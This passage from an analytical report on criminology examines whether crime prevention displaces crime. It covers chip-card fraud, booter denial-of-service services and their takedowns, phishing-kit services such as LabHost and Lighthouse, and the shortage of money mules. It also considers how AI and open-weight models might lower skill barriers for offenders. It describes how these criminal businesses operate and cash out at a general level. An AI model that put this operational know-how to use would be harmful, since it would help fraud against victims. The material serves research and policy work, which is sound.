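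Finding an unaffected place for comparison is difficult. The United States would be a poor comparison for Britain because British counterfeiting had moved there. Even a good comparison of rates could not show who committed the extra fraud. Researchers would need records of individual offenders to see whether people who once used counterfeit cards later turned to remote purchases.

American figures come closer to this test because they include loss rates. In October 2015 the card networks shifted liability for counterfeit fraud to whichever party, the shop or the bank, had not adopted chips. According to King, between 2015 and 2016 in-person losses fell from 12.2 to 9.3 cents per $100 spent, while remote losses rose from 15.5 to 18.7 cents. Total card fraud rose from $7.1bn to $7.5bn, slightly more slowly than spending.

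In-person fraud cost about $0.9bn less in 2016 than it would have at its 2015 rate, and remote fraud cost about $0.8bn more. If chips caused both changes, displacement cancelled most of the benefit, but one year of national data without a comparison group is not enough to establish that they did. The remote rate might have risen anyway, for example because criminals had obtained more stolen card numbers.

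More recent American data do not settle the matter. The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* (2025) puts average debit card fraud losses at 17.6 cents per $100 of purchases in 2023. That average combines in-person and remote purchases and leaves out credit cards, so it cannot be compared with King's rates.

### How often prevention displaces crime

Criminologists have looked for displacement in many other settings. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding instead of trying to change offenders. Displacement appeared in 26% of the 574 observations from the 102 evaluations that allowed some check for it.

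Diffusion of benefits, the opposite of displacement, appeared in 27%. This means that crime also fell among places or targets that the measure did not protect. The fall in thefts of Hyundais and Kias without the new software may be an example, since offenders often can't tell which targets a measure protects. When displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the project's gain, although only 13 of the studies had enough data to assess the overall effect.

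These percentages are shares of observations, so an evaluation that made several checks counts several times. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each case was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. That is a looser standard than measuring an effect, and the Center advises treating the numbers as a general guide.

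Later reviews reach similar conclusions. One review of 43 quasi-experimental studies of measures applied across medium-sized or large areas found that displacement was uncommon at that scale too. *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), an overview from the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN), concludes that displacement is often outweighed by offenders giving up and by benefits spreading beyond the original targets. It notes that much crime depends on particular places, such as an industrial area that empties after closing time. If such a place is fenced and lit, a thief may have nowhere equally good to go.

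This is strong evidence against the hydraulic view, in which blocked offenders nearly always turn to another crime, but it is a weaker guide to online fraud. Evaluators usually look for displacement in the surrounding streets, where they would have missed British counterfeiting that moved to American shops. Moving is also easier online, because a fraudster can try another bank's customers without travelling. The 26% is therefore not an estimate of how many online fraudsters would switch if someone blocked their usual method.

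### When a crime becomes easier

AI raises the question in reverse. If it makes a fraud easier, the resulting offences may add to the total or replace other offences that the same people would have committed:

**net change = new offences − other offences that the same people gave up**

Suppose a new tool leads to 1,000 extra frauds of one type in a year. People who would otherwise have committed no crime carry out 700 of them, and existing offenders carry out the other 300 in place of 300 frauds of another type. The net increase in fraud is then 700. Counts of crimes that involve AI can exaggerate the change even more, because a fraudster who starts using a chatbot to write his messages raises the count even if he commits no more frauds than before.

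Prevention studies measure what existing offenders do after a crime becomes harder, so they cannot provide the missing number. Making a crime easier can also attract people who were not committing any crimes, as the Kia videos probably did.

The spread of the internet is a closer precedent for AI, since it made many frauds easier to attempt on a large scale. Burglary, car theft and assault fell in many countries over the same decades, and several criminologists suggested that offenders had moved online. If they were right, much of the growth in online crime replaced other crime, and total crime rose far less than online crime did.

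Farrell and Birks (2018), in *Did cybercrime cause the crime drop?*, reject this explanation, mainly because of the dates. Burglary and theft in the United States had been falling since the early 1980s, and property crime in England and Wales peaked in 1992–93. In 1993 only about 2% of Americans and 0.5% of people in Britain had used the internet. Poorer households, which are more often associated with offending, got access later. When online crime grew quickly in the 2000s, physical crime did not fall any faster than before.

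Farrell and Birks also doubt that online crime is much of a substitute for physical crime. It requires different skills and tools and mostly offers different rewards, so they find it implausible that teenage joyriders took up phishing. Phone theft rose while other thefts fell, which would be odd if thieves were switching from street theft to online crime. Better security explains more of the detail. For instance, burglaries with forced entry declined while those without it did not, as one would expect if locks and windows had improved. They conclude that physical crime fell because there were fewer opportunities for it, and that online crime rose independently as its opportunities grew.

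Fernando Miró-Llinares and Asier Moneva disagreed in *What about cyberspace (and cybercrime alongside it)?* (2019). They argued that the internet had moved criminal opportunities from physical to virtual space, and that video games and other online activities kept many young people at home. They also suggested that some offenders had switched to online crime more recently. The argument about young people does not require anyone to switch, since a teenager who spends his evenings playing games may never start stealing cars or committing fraud. The internet would then reduce physical crime, but the new online offences would still be additional because other people committed them.

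Farrell and Birks (2020) replied in *Further rejection of the cybercrime hypothesis* that the critics had misrepresented their argument and added nothing new. They wrote that if some offenders did switch about 15 years after physical crime began to fall, that would support their original thesis, because the switch would have come too late to cause the fall.

Farrell and Birks have the better case on what started the decline. But some of today's online fraud could still be replacing other crime, even if offenders switched too late to cause the decline, and the dates don't show how much. In their first paper, Farrell and Birks accepted that offenders might plausibly move into internet-assisted fraud if they noticed the opportunity and acquired the skills. They also quoted the criminologist Michael Levi, who wrote in 2017 that it was unclear how far online offenders and past offline offenders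 were the same people. National crime trends don't show how much the two groups overlap.

The argument that joyriders would not become phishers depends partly on skill, and AI weakens that part because a car thief no longer has to learn to write a convincing email. But the two crimes still offer different rewards. Existing fraudsters can switch more easily, because they already want money and may already have a way to cash out. They are likely to give up some other fraud to make time for an AI-assisted one, so total fraud will rise by less than the number of AI-assisted frauds they commit. Newcomers who were committing no other crime have nothing to give up, so every fraud they complete adds to the total.

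## Attacks for hire: websites that sell denial-of-service attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or an internet connection with so much traffic that nobody can use it. Launching one used to take technical skill or a crowd of helpers. A booter is a website that launches the attack for a small fee after the customer opens an account and enters the target's address. The name comes from online gaming, where players "boot" an opponent by knocking them offline during a match.

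Booters are an example of crime-as-a-service, the sale or rental of criminal tools and labour to people who could not produce them. In one respect they are a closer precedent for AI than the Kia videos, because a booter does the technical work itself, while the videos taught a technique that the thief still had to carry out. Like a joyrider, the customer has nothing to cash out. Almost everyone willing to commit this crime is able to, provided they have a few dollars and can find a working site. In the formula for the number of crimes, the number of attacks then depends mainly on how many people are willing and how often they attack.

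### Cheap attacks and young customers

Protesters made denial-of-service attacks famous through the campaigns of the Anonymous movement, in which thousands of people used their own computers to flood a target with traffic, as a digital sit-in. Splinter groups later generated the same traffic without a crowd and used it to harass people. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, describes how gamers then became a mass market for these attacks, turning a rare crime with serious effects into a common one.

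A month's subscription typically cost $10 to $20, according to *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019). That bought attacks strong enough to disrupt a home connection or a website without specialist protection. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) notes that most attacks last only five to ten minutes, though customers can run several in a row. Gamers use them to beat opponents, and teenagers have used them to disrupt online exams. The harm is usually minor, but an attack aimed at one player can also cut off other people on the same network.

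Around 2019 the biggest booter carried out 30,000 to 50,000 attacks a day, according to the trade publication Professional Security. Webstresser, which police closed in April 2018, had over 136,000 registered users, as Kelly reported in *DDoS Marketplace Shut Down After Europol Operation*. A DDoS (distributed denial-of-service) attack is sent from many machines at once. Europol, the EU's police agency, linked Webstresser to more than four million attacks, according to Sophos' *access denied worlds largest denial of service site busted* (2018).

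That is about 30 attacks per account, but the average is a poor measure of participation, because some people register and never buy, one person can hold several accounts, and a few heavy users can raise the average. There may be far more accounts than offenders. *Operation PowerOFF* (Paganini, 2026) reports that police found more than three million accounts in booters' databases, but put the number of people using the 53 domains they shut down at just over 75,000. Booter operators interviewed for *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) said that customer turnover was high and that most customers bought a few attacks and then stopped.

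Police believe that many customers are minors, and attacks rise during school holidays. Few customers take precautions against being identified. When police redirected seized booter sites to a warning page, Vu and colleagues recorded the visits, only about 2% of which came through a known proxy or similar service that hides the visitor's address. At one service for disguising cryptocurrency payments, by contrast, more than 60% of transactions came through such tools. Many booter customers wrongly believed that the attacks were legal, or that nobody would enforce the law against them. Booters encouraged this belief by describing themselves as tools for testing a website's resilience.

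### The work behind a booter

Only about fifty booters operated at any one time, and the ten largest carried out nearly all the attacks. Many of the others were shop fronts that resold a larger booter's capacity. One operator told the researchers that "70% of my power comes from other sites".

*Cybercrime is (often) boring* draws on interviews with people who ran booters, and on messages from criminal forums and chat channels. The operators spent most of their time on maintenance, which meant renting and configuring servers, moving them when hosting companies banned them, handling payments and answering customers who couldn't get the service to work. Ready-made code made it easy to set up a booter, but keeping one online took constant attention. Competent people willing to manage the servers were scarce, and when one left, the booter could quickly lose its reputation and customers.

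The work was dull and earned little respect from other hackers. Some operators liked it at first because it brought in money while they played games, but many grew tired of it. One said that after almost a year he had "lost all motivation, and really didn't care anymore". *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a summary on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, concludes that people are far more likely to leave such work through burnout than arrest.

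A booter therefore removes the skill barrier for its customers, because a few people do the technical work for them. The number of people willing to do routine technical chores for modest pay limits the supply of attacks. Gottfredson and Hirschi would expect such people to be rare among offenders.

### Measuring attacks and police action

Booters leave unusually good evidence of how often people use them. In many of their attacks, the booter tricks other people's badly configured machines into sending large amounts of data to the victim. Researchers at Cambridge run decoy machines, or honeypots, that appear to have this weakness but record the intended victim of each attack instead of sending the data. The network has collected data since 2014 and now has around 80 active sensors, according to *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre* (Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton, 2025).

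*Booting the Booters* combined these records with the running totals of attacks that booters display on their websites. Operators have a reason to inflate those totals, so the study excluded one site with implausibly round numbers and checked the rest for statistical signs of fabrication. The two sources were only moderately correlated, but both showed large falls at the same times.

The researchers then used an interrupted time series, a method that estimates what would have happened without an event from the pattern before and after it. In simplified form, their model was:

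**ln(expected attacks in a week) = constant + trend + time of year + effect of the event**

The underlying growth in attacks was about 1% a week. The coefficient for a set of FBI seizures in December 2018 was −0.393, which means that attacks were about 32% below the expected number (*e*^−0.393 ≈ 0.68). The table gives the estimates for five events from *Booting the Booters* and Vu and colleagues' results for two later rounds of seizures.

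| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Closure of the booter section on HackForums, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of a man linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Closure of Webstresser and arrest of its administrators, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of an author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizure of 15 domains and arrest of three operators, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |
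| Seizure of 49 domains, December 2022 | −20% to −40% | About 6 weeks |
| Seizure of 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear change | None |

The estimates for 2016 to 2018 should be treated with some caution because the researchers first looked for periods when attacks fell below the expected level and then matched them to events in the news. Police acted against booters so often in those years that some falls would have coincided with an action by chance. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that unknown factors may have caused the falls.

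### Arrests, sentences and closures

Arrests alone seem to have done little. The 2021 study counted 45 arrests in five campaigns. Three of those campaigns accounted for 38 of the arrests, and attacks did not change significantly after them. The other two campaigns also closed important booters. Operators outside the United States and Europe felt fairly safe from arrest, and those who heard about a conviction tended to assume that the offender had made a mistake they would avoid.

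Sentencing had no consistent effect. After the sentencing in the vDOS case, which was British, attacks fell by 37% in Russia and 30% in France but by 20% in Britain. The large fall after the Mirai sentencing may have had another cause, because some big booters were temporarily offline around then for unrelated reasons. Nobody discussed sentencing in the chat channels the researchers studied.

Closing places where people bought attacks worked better. HackForums, a large English-language hacking forum, removed its booter section after an FBI agent called the owner. Customers lost the main place where they could compare services, and no replacement attracted a similar crowd. Attacks fell for about three months, but the vDOS arrests and a huge attack that disrupted Twitter and Netflix came within weeks of the closure and could also have frightened some customers away.

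The closure of Webstresser, a single booter, had a smaller and shorter effect, although other booters had been reselling its capacity. Attacks on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, probably in retaliation against the Dutch police, who had led the operation. The FBI's broader action that December closed two of the three largest booters, and the third eventually carried out about 60% of the attacks that booters reported.

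APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) describes a separate study of the FBI seizures. This study found a smaller reduction in attacks than the Cambridge researchers did, possibly because it covered only a few months and could not allow for the time of year. One booter moved to a spare domain it had already registered, which was among the world's million most popular sites within three days. The badly configured machines that booters exploit also remained online.

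### Warning people before they buy

From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for adverts on Google. When people in the UK aged 16 to 24 searched for booters, they saw a message saying that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds.

Attacks on British targets stopped growing while the adverts ran. Collier and colleagues compared them with attacks on American targets, setting both to 100 in June 2016. The slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 during 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. The researchers could use the victim's country as a rough guide to the attacker's because games usually match players with others nearby.

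This comparison is stronger evidence than a fall after a court case, because the adverts ran in only one of the two countries and the difference lasted for months. But it covers only two countries, and something else could have slowed British growth. Attacks on British targets jumped in August and then began rising again. Vu and colleagues report that similar adverts in other European countries had mixed short-term effects.

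The researchers also infer from the British result that the earlier growth came from new customers rather than from existing ones attacking more often, because existing customers already knew where to buy attacks and were unlikely to see the adverts. That fits the high turnover that operators described. But if most customers soon stop, attacks would have fallen steeply had the adverts kept out every newcomer. Attacks only levelled off, so the adverts probably deterred some newcomers while enough others joined to replace the customers who left.

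Small practical obstacles also deter customers. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Some of the rest may have moved to another booter, so 89% is an upper limit on the share who stopped buying attacks.

### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

In December 2022 the FBI, the National Crime Agency and the Dutch police began a larger operation. They seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, which took about half of the working booters offline. In May 2023 they seized 13 more domains. The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters that let people register and then warned them they had been dealing with the police.

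Vu and colleagues measured the effect of the December seizures with two honeypot networks, attack alerts from the network company NETSCOUT, and the attack totals that booters reported. After allowing for trend and season, the kind of attack booters usually sell fell by an estimated 39% and 43% in the honeypot data and 16% in NETSCOUT's, and the booters' totals fell by 13%. All four falls were significant, but the honeypot estimates are imprecise, and the Cambridge network's data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from 3% to 62%. Attacks had also fallen in two of the four sources the previous Christmas, when there was no takedown, so the seizures may not account for the whole drop.

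Attacks had recovered about six weeks later. Of the 48 booters, 25 came back under new domains, half of them within 19 hours. The new sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. But the two largest booters, which carried out more than half of all reported attacks, had survived, and new small ones met much of the remaining demand. All 11 booters that police seized in May 2023 returned, and attacks hardly changed.

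The operation may have had a slower effect on attitudes. Five years earlier, users of HackForums had mostly mocked the British police for lacking the skill to catch anyone. After the takedowns, more of them worried about arrest, and fewer claimed that booting was legal. The fake sites drew only about 7,000 visits in two months, but their larger purpose, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, was to make customers wonder whether the next booter belonged to the police. By April 2026, the international campaign had moved into a "prevention phase", according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). This phase included more search adverts aimed at young people and the removal of over 100 web addresses from search results.

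The temporary falls suggest that many customers lacked the skill to launch attacks themselves, since closing the websites would otherwise have made little difference. The quick recoveries suggest that demand outlasted the closures and that people found another seller instead of learning the technique. Vu and colleagues argue that limiting these attacks to skilled individuals again would be a policy success, which amounts to restoring the skill barrier.

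None of the studies counts how many people would never have attacked anyone without booters, which lowered the skill needed almost to zero. There were probably a great many, given the low price, the short involvement of most customers and their lack of technical caution. But most were casual offenders, and many soon lost interest and stopped. Customers in the chat channels often called booting boring or childish, and HackForums users gradually turned towards fraud and small scams.

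### Whether the same controls would work on AI

AI changes little for someone who wants to knock a rival offline, because cheap websites called booters already let people do this without any skill. Booters also supply the servers that flood the target with traffic, and a chatbot's advice does not replace those servers.

AI could matter more to the people who run booters. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) regard the difficulty of automating dull administrative work as a key obstacle to the growth of many criminal businesses. An AI agent that answered customers and moved servers after a ban would ease the shortage of people willing to do this tedious work. Hughes and colleagues found little sign of widespread disruption by AI, but their study appeared in March 2026 and doesn't cover later agents.

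For other crimes, the booter studies are useful mainly as evidence about controls. A company that runs an AI system on its own servers can see what users ask for, so it can warn them when they show interest in a crime, much as the search adverts did, or refuse to help. Criminal interest is harder to recognise in AI requests than in searches for booters, though, because a request for a persuasive email or networking code often has a lawful purpose. The British adverts also corrected a mistaken belief that booting was legal. Few would-be fraudsters think fraud is legal, so a warning would have to work by making them more afraid of being caught.

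Police can seize a booter because its business is illegal, but they can't close a general AI system with many lawful users. Although the system's owner can close individual accounts, people who lose one may open another or try a competitor, as booter customers did. Criminal services that resell access to a mainstream AI system would be more vulnerable because, like the small booters that relied on Webstresser, they could all fail at once if their supplier cut them off.

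Most of these controls don't work on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Nobody else sees the requests, and there is no account to close or operator to arrest. Seized booters returned after a day or two, but a downloaded model keeps working without interruption on every computer that has a copy. Police could still place adverts beside searches for models without safeguards. Running a capable model also takes suitable hardware and some effort, which may discourage casual users like those who gave up when PayPal stopped working. A seller could remove that inconvenience by offering the model through a website, but police could then seize the site and pursue its operator.

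Controls on the crime itself apply whether the attacker uses a booter, an AI agent or their own skill. Many booter attacks work only because some networks let computers send traffic under a false address. Companies that run parts of the internet have been working to stop this since 2021, and each network that blocks such traffic removes a source of attacks.

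## Phishing kits: mass entry, low earnings and the problem of cashing out

Phishing is the theft of passwords, card numbers and other details by posing as an organisation the victim trusts, usually in a message that links to a fake website. Phishers, like booter customers, can now rent the technical part of the crime for a small fee. But phishers must still turn the stolen details into money, a step that booter customers don't face. Phishing is therefore a better guide than booting to what happens when one step of a crime becomes easy and later steps stay hard.

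### From hand-built pages to rented ones

The first phishers had to copy a bank's web page, write a form that saved whatever visitors typed, find a server for it and send out the messages. A phishing kit removes much of that work by packaging the copied pages with the code behind them. Such software soon became cheap. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) mentions a phisher in a 2006 newspaper story who had bought what he needed for $60.

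One British student created and supplied 1,052 phishing kits aimed at 69 organisations in 24 countries, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *University student who sold phishing kits to fraudsters jailed* (2025). Prosecutors estimated the losses at £100m or more. He also gave buyers technical support over Telegram, and continued to do so after his first arrest. Some buyers evidently still needed help even with a kit.

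Other kits were free, but many contained hidden code that sent a copy of the stolen details to the kit's author, as Marco Cova, Christopher Kruegel and Giovanni Vigna found in *There Is No Free Phish* (2008). This gave authors a reason to give kits away, because beginners did the work and took the risk while the author could use the stolen card or password first. Experienced phishers were more likely to spot the code, so it probably did the most harm to the novices whom free kits had attracted.

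The practice seems to have lasted. SniperDz, a platform that had operated since at least 2015, offered free fake pages and hosting. Poireault reports in *Interpol Dismantles SniperDz Phishing-as-a-Service Platform* (2026) that security researchers suggested the platform paid for itself by collecting the details its users stole. The researchers linked SniperDz to more than 140,000 phishing pages in 2023 and 2024.

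Subscription services do more for the customer than kits do. The operator hosts the pages, collects the stolen details and answers questions, so the customer no longer needs to run a server.

### LabHost

LabHost opened in 2021 and advertised itself as a "one-stop shop for phishing". Customers chose a fake site from a catalogue or ordered a new one. The service also helped them send text messages, obtain banks' one-time passcodes, and manage the details they stole, according to the FBI's *Phishing Domains Associated with LabHost PhaaS Platform Users* (2025). The BBC reported in *Mastermind of 'one-stop shop' fraud website with one million victims jailed* (2025) that many customers lacked technical skills.

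Police closed LabHost in April 2024. The Metropolitan Police's *Law enforcement infiltrates fraud platform used by thousands of criminals worldwide* (2024) reports that LabHost had 2,000 registered, paying users at the start of that year, who had created more than 40,000 fraudulent sites. The FBI puts the number of users at about 10,000, and The Irish Post (2025) reports nearly 13,000 subscribers. The larger figures may include people who had already left.

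LabHost's income suggests that many customers did leave. heise online's *Europol takes down phishing service platform Labhost* reports that the service received $1,173,000 over its lifetime and charged an average of $249 a month. That income would pay for about 4,700 months of membership, or a little over two months each for 2,000 users and two weeks each for 10,000. Unless police traced only part of the payments, most customers either stayed briefly or paid much less than the average fee. Most booter customers also bought a few attacks and stopped.

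The victims far outnumbered the offenders. Police found that LabHost had obtained 480,000 card numbers, 64,000 PINs and more than a million passwords. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Man who created 'one-stop shop for phishing' jailed* (2025) estimates at least a million victims in 91 countries, with losses of more than £32m in the UK and at least £100m worldwide.

The £100m that victims lost over more than two years comes to £50,000 per user if divided among 2,000 users, and less than £8,000 if divided among 13,000. These averages don't show how much offenders kept, and a few heavy users may have taken most of the money.

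Police arrested 37 suspects in four days and sent messages to another 800 users, telling them how much they had paid LabHost and how much data they had received. The man who created the site earned $230,000 from it and was sentenced to eight and a half years.

### Services pursued in 2025 and 2026

The trade continued after LabHost closed. In November 2025 Google sued 25 unnamed people over Lighthouse, a service based in China whose customers sent texts about unpaid road tolls and undelivered parcels. It offered over 600 templates for fake sites, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Google's *A dual strategy* estimates that Lighthouse stole between 12.7 million and 115 million American cards, a range too wide to be much use for estimating losses.

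Google sued the operators of another Chinese service, Outsider, in June 2026, and the FBI seized its main servers, thousands of domains and about $100,000. Outsider cost $88 a week or $200 a month and required little technical skill, according to InternetUA's *Google подав до суду на масштабну китайську мережу* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the lawsuit. Google accuses Outsider's operators of using AI systems, including Google's own Gemini, to copy websites. Even without AI, customers had many fake pages to choose from, because the service offered more than 290 ready-made templates.

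Researchers found more than 700 new phishing pages within a month after the seizure, Mascellino reports in *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* (2026). They had linked more than 10,000 domains to Outsider before the seizure.

The table includes two later cases. German and American authorities dismantled Kratos, a service with more than 1,800 customers (Claessens, *Les autorités allemandes font tomber Kratos*, 2026). Microsoft took EvilTokens offline, and British police arrested two men (Greig, *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, 2026).

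| Service | Action against it | Customers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabHost | Closure and 37 arrests, April 2024 | 2,000 to 13,000 | $249 a month on average |
| Lighthouse | Google lawsuit, November 2025 | No reliable count | No figure |
| SniperDz | Closure and arrest of its main developer, announced June 2026 | Over 7,300 Telegram subscribers | Free |
| Outsider | Google lawsuit and FBI seizures, June 2026 | Over 230 buyers in its main Telegram group | $88 a week or $200 a month |
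| Kratos | Closure and arrest of its administrator, July 2026 | Over 1,800 | No figure |
| EvilTokens | Closure and two arrests, September 2026 | No figure | $1,500 to join, then $500 a month |

Loss estimates for these services may be unreliable. The FBI connects Outsider with 3.87 million stolen cards and $1.9 billion in losses, or about $490 a card. That is so close to $500 that it may be an assumed average rather than a measured one. Google directly recorded the theft of only 36,000 cards, though it could see only part of the operation.

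Interisle Consulting Group's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) counted nearly two million phishing attacks in the year to April 2025, over 180% more than in 2021. There is an old argument that this kind of growth shows that phishing pays poorly.

### Why more phishing can mean less money

Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio, two researchers at Microsoft, compared phishing to fishing in open water. Any boat can fish there, and each captain gains from one more trip, while the damage to the stock falls on everyone. The fleet ends up catching less than a smaller fleet would. In Herley and Florêncio's model the stock is the money that phishers could steal:

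**change in stock = new phishable money − *m* × money stolen**

The multiplier *m* is at least 1, because a victim who loses one sum usually guards the rest more carefully. For the stock to stay the same size, phishers can steal only as much as new money replaces. The total stolen is zero when there is no phishing, and it would fall to zero again if everyone were successfully attacked every day, because the stock would soon run out. The total peaks somewhere between these extremes.

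Suppose that each phisher's daily take is $100 minus $1 for every phisher at work:

| Phishers | Daily take of each | Total stolen per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $90 | $900 |
| 50 | $50 | $2,500 |
| 80 | $20 | $1,600 |
| 90 | $10 | $900 |

In a simple example, a gang that controlled all phishing would never employ more than 50 people, because any more would reduce the total stolen. But nobody controls phishing, so people keep joining as long as it pays better than their alternatives. If they could earn $20 a day elsewhere, they join until there are 80 phishers, each earning $20. If a kit then makes phishing easy enough for people who could earn only $10 elsewhere, the number of phishers rises to 90, each earns $10, and the total stolen falls by 44%, from $1,600 to $900 a day.

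Herley told Dark Reading, in *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, that automation lowers the barrier to entry and the return, because "low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs". The rise in phishing attacks would then be a sign that phishers have to work harder for the same money, just as trawlers stay at sea longer when fish are scarce.

The first row of the table shows when this conclusion fails. Suppose that only ten people have the skill to phish, so each earns $90 and together they steal $900. If a tool lets anyone join, the number of phishers rises to 80 and the total stolen rises to $1,600, even though each phisher's earnings fall to $20. Herley and Florêncio accept that a barrier to newcomers can keep the total stolen below its peak. Their prediction that easier phishing reduces total theft applies to a crime that is already crowded, not to one, such as breaking into company networks,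 that few people have had the skill to attempt.

They argued that phishing was already crowded by 2008, citing a survey in which 66% of people had received phishing emails. Later British figures for remote card fraud are consistent with crowding, since cases more than doubled while total losses hardly changed. But banks' one-time passcodes could have reduced the average loss even without crowding.

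The ways of reaching victims are also fixed in the model. In practice, texts about road tolls reach people who have learned to distrust emails from their bank, and Lighthouse's customers later set up fake online shops, which need no message at all. Each new approach gives phishers a fresh stock of potential victims for a while. How long that lasts depends on how quickly others copy the approach, and kits make copying quick. Herley and Florêncio point out that privateers' unusual profits from attacking Spanish and French ships in the 1620s disappeared within four years.

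### How much phishers earn

Herley and Florêncio also estimated phishers' income directly. Two independent measurements, one from a browser toolbar and one from the records of phishing sites, suggested that about 0.37% of web users typed a password into a fake site each year. They assumed that half of these people lost money, and took $200 as the typical loss:

**165 million American web users × 0.0037 × 0.5 × $200 ≈ $61 million a year**

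Other researchers had counted 113,000 participants in online markets for stolen data. If they had shared the $61 million equally, each would have earned about $540 a year.

Herley and Florêncio acknowledge that this is a rough figure. It is based on the median loss of $200, which understates the total when a few people lose a great deal. Using the same survey's mean loss of $886 would raise the total to about $270 million and the average income to about $2,400. Herley and Florêncio distrusted the mean because one exaggerated answer can distort it. In another survey, including one respondent who claimed to have lost $485,000 would have raised the national estimate for identity theft from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion. The number of phishers is just as uncertain, since some of the 113,000 may have had several accounts or committed other crimes.

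Herley and Florêncio suggest that phishing continues despite the low pay because stories of easy money attract newcomers to replace the many who quit. Experienced phishers may then earn more by selling tools to these newcomers than by using the tools themselves.

LabHost fits only part of this account. Its short memberships suggest high turnover, but its customers did not overpay on average. Victims lost about £100 for every £1 that LabHost received, so even if offenders kept only a tenth of the losses, they made about £10 for every £1 they paid. The open-water model predicts a rush of new customers until that profit disappeared. Fear of arrest may have kept some people out, and others may have found that they could collect card numbers but couldn't turn them into money.

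### The shortage of people to move the money

A thief who has the password to a bank account can't simply send the money to himself, because the bank can trace the transfer and often reverse it. He needs a money mule, someone who receives the stolen money and passes it on in a form the bank cannot recover, such as cash. When the bank discovers the fraud, it reverses the transfer to the mule, who has to cover the loss.

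Florêncio and Herley argued in *Is Everything We Know about Password Stealing Wrong?* (2012) that mules, rather than passwords, are the scarce input. Suppose a gang has 10,000 stolen passwords and 20 mules, each of whom can receive five transfers before the bank closes the account. The gang can complete 100 thefts. If a better phishing kit brings in another 10,000 passwords, the gang can still complete only 100. Five more mules would raise the number to 125.

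Prices offer some evidence of a shortage of mules. Stolen account details sold in bulk for pennies per dollar of the claimed balance, which makes sense if most buyers couldn't withdraw the money. But Herley and Florêncio, in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, link such prices to dishonesty and uncertainty in these markets. A buyer who expects most sellers to cheat will pay little even for details that work, so low prices alone do not prove the shortage.

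LabHost's operators charged customers about 1% of what victims lost. They could probably have charged much more if making a convincing fake site had been the hardest step. Competition from other kits also kept the price down, but there were competing kits only because many people could make them.

Fraud using the Lighthouse phishing kit still takes a lot of labour after the technical work is done. Customers' phishing sites try to add each stolen card to a mobile wallet on a phone the criminals control, and the bank then sends the victim an approval code. The code soon expires, so someone has to be on duty to use it. Other people use the phones to buy goods. The wider criminal network behind Lighthouse boasted of having more than 300 "front desk staff" around the world, mainly to support its fraud and cash-out schemes. Krebs on Security notes that the network sent mules to countries such as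 Singapore and Australia.

In its lawsuit, Google describes separate groups that write the software, supply lists of targets, send messages, turn the stolen details into money and recruit members. Google states that none of the schemes could earn anything unless these groups worked together. It had a legal reason to stress their cooperation, because it was suing under a law against organised racketeering. But security researchers who had followed these groups for years also described the cash-out work.

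Forum posts suggest that few offenders cover the whole crime script. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, from 2018 to January 2026. They divided fraud into six stages, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the proceeds. Of 50,761 accounts, 71.6% posted about only one stage. The stolen-card community had 19,495 users and the laundering community had 3,478.

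Posts are an imperfect measure of ability. Someone with a reliable launderer has little reason to discuss him on a public forum, and someone who posts only about cards may have a partner who handles the money. Still, the figures suggest that a beginner on Dread would find far more people working on the early steps of the crime script than on the final ones.

### What criminals can buy

A shortage of mules would matter less if criminals could hire them as easily as they rent a fake site. Rolf van Wegberg and colleagues examined this in *Plug and Prey?* (2018), using records from eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017. They listed the components that common types of cybercrime require and checked whether the markets sold each one.

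Most components were available in some form, but buyers often had few options and sales were modest. Van Wegberg and colleagues estimated total revenue from cybercrime products at at least $15 million over the whole period, which is small compared with the losses from these crimes. Cash-out services had the most listings and earned the most money.

That result fits the bottleneck argument, since criminals spent most on the step they found hardest to do themselves. It also weakens the argument a little, because they could buy some help with cashing out. The study probably missed a good deal of trade, because many criminals sell through private contacts, their own websites and, more recently, Telegram. LabHost alone took in more than $1 million in under three years.

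A customer who buys each component separately also has to fit them together. He has to judge which sellers are honest, send the stolen details to someone who can use them quickly, and recover his share from people he has never met. A subscription service reduces this work when it combines several steps. Lighthouse's support channels, for example, helped members find collaborators. A beginner who joined could gain not only software but also the contacts that social learning theory predicts newcomers will lack.

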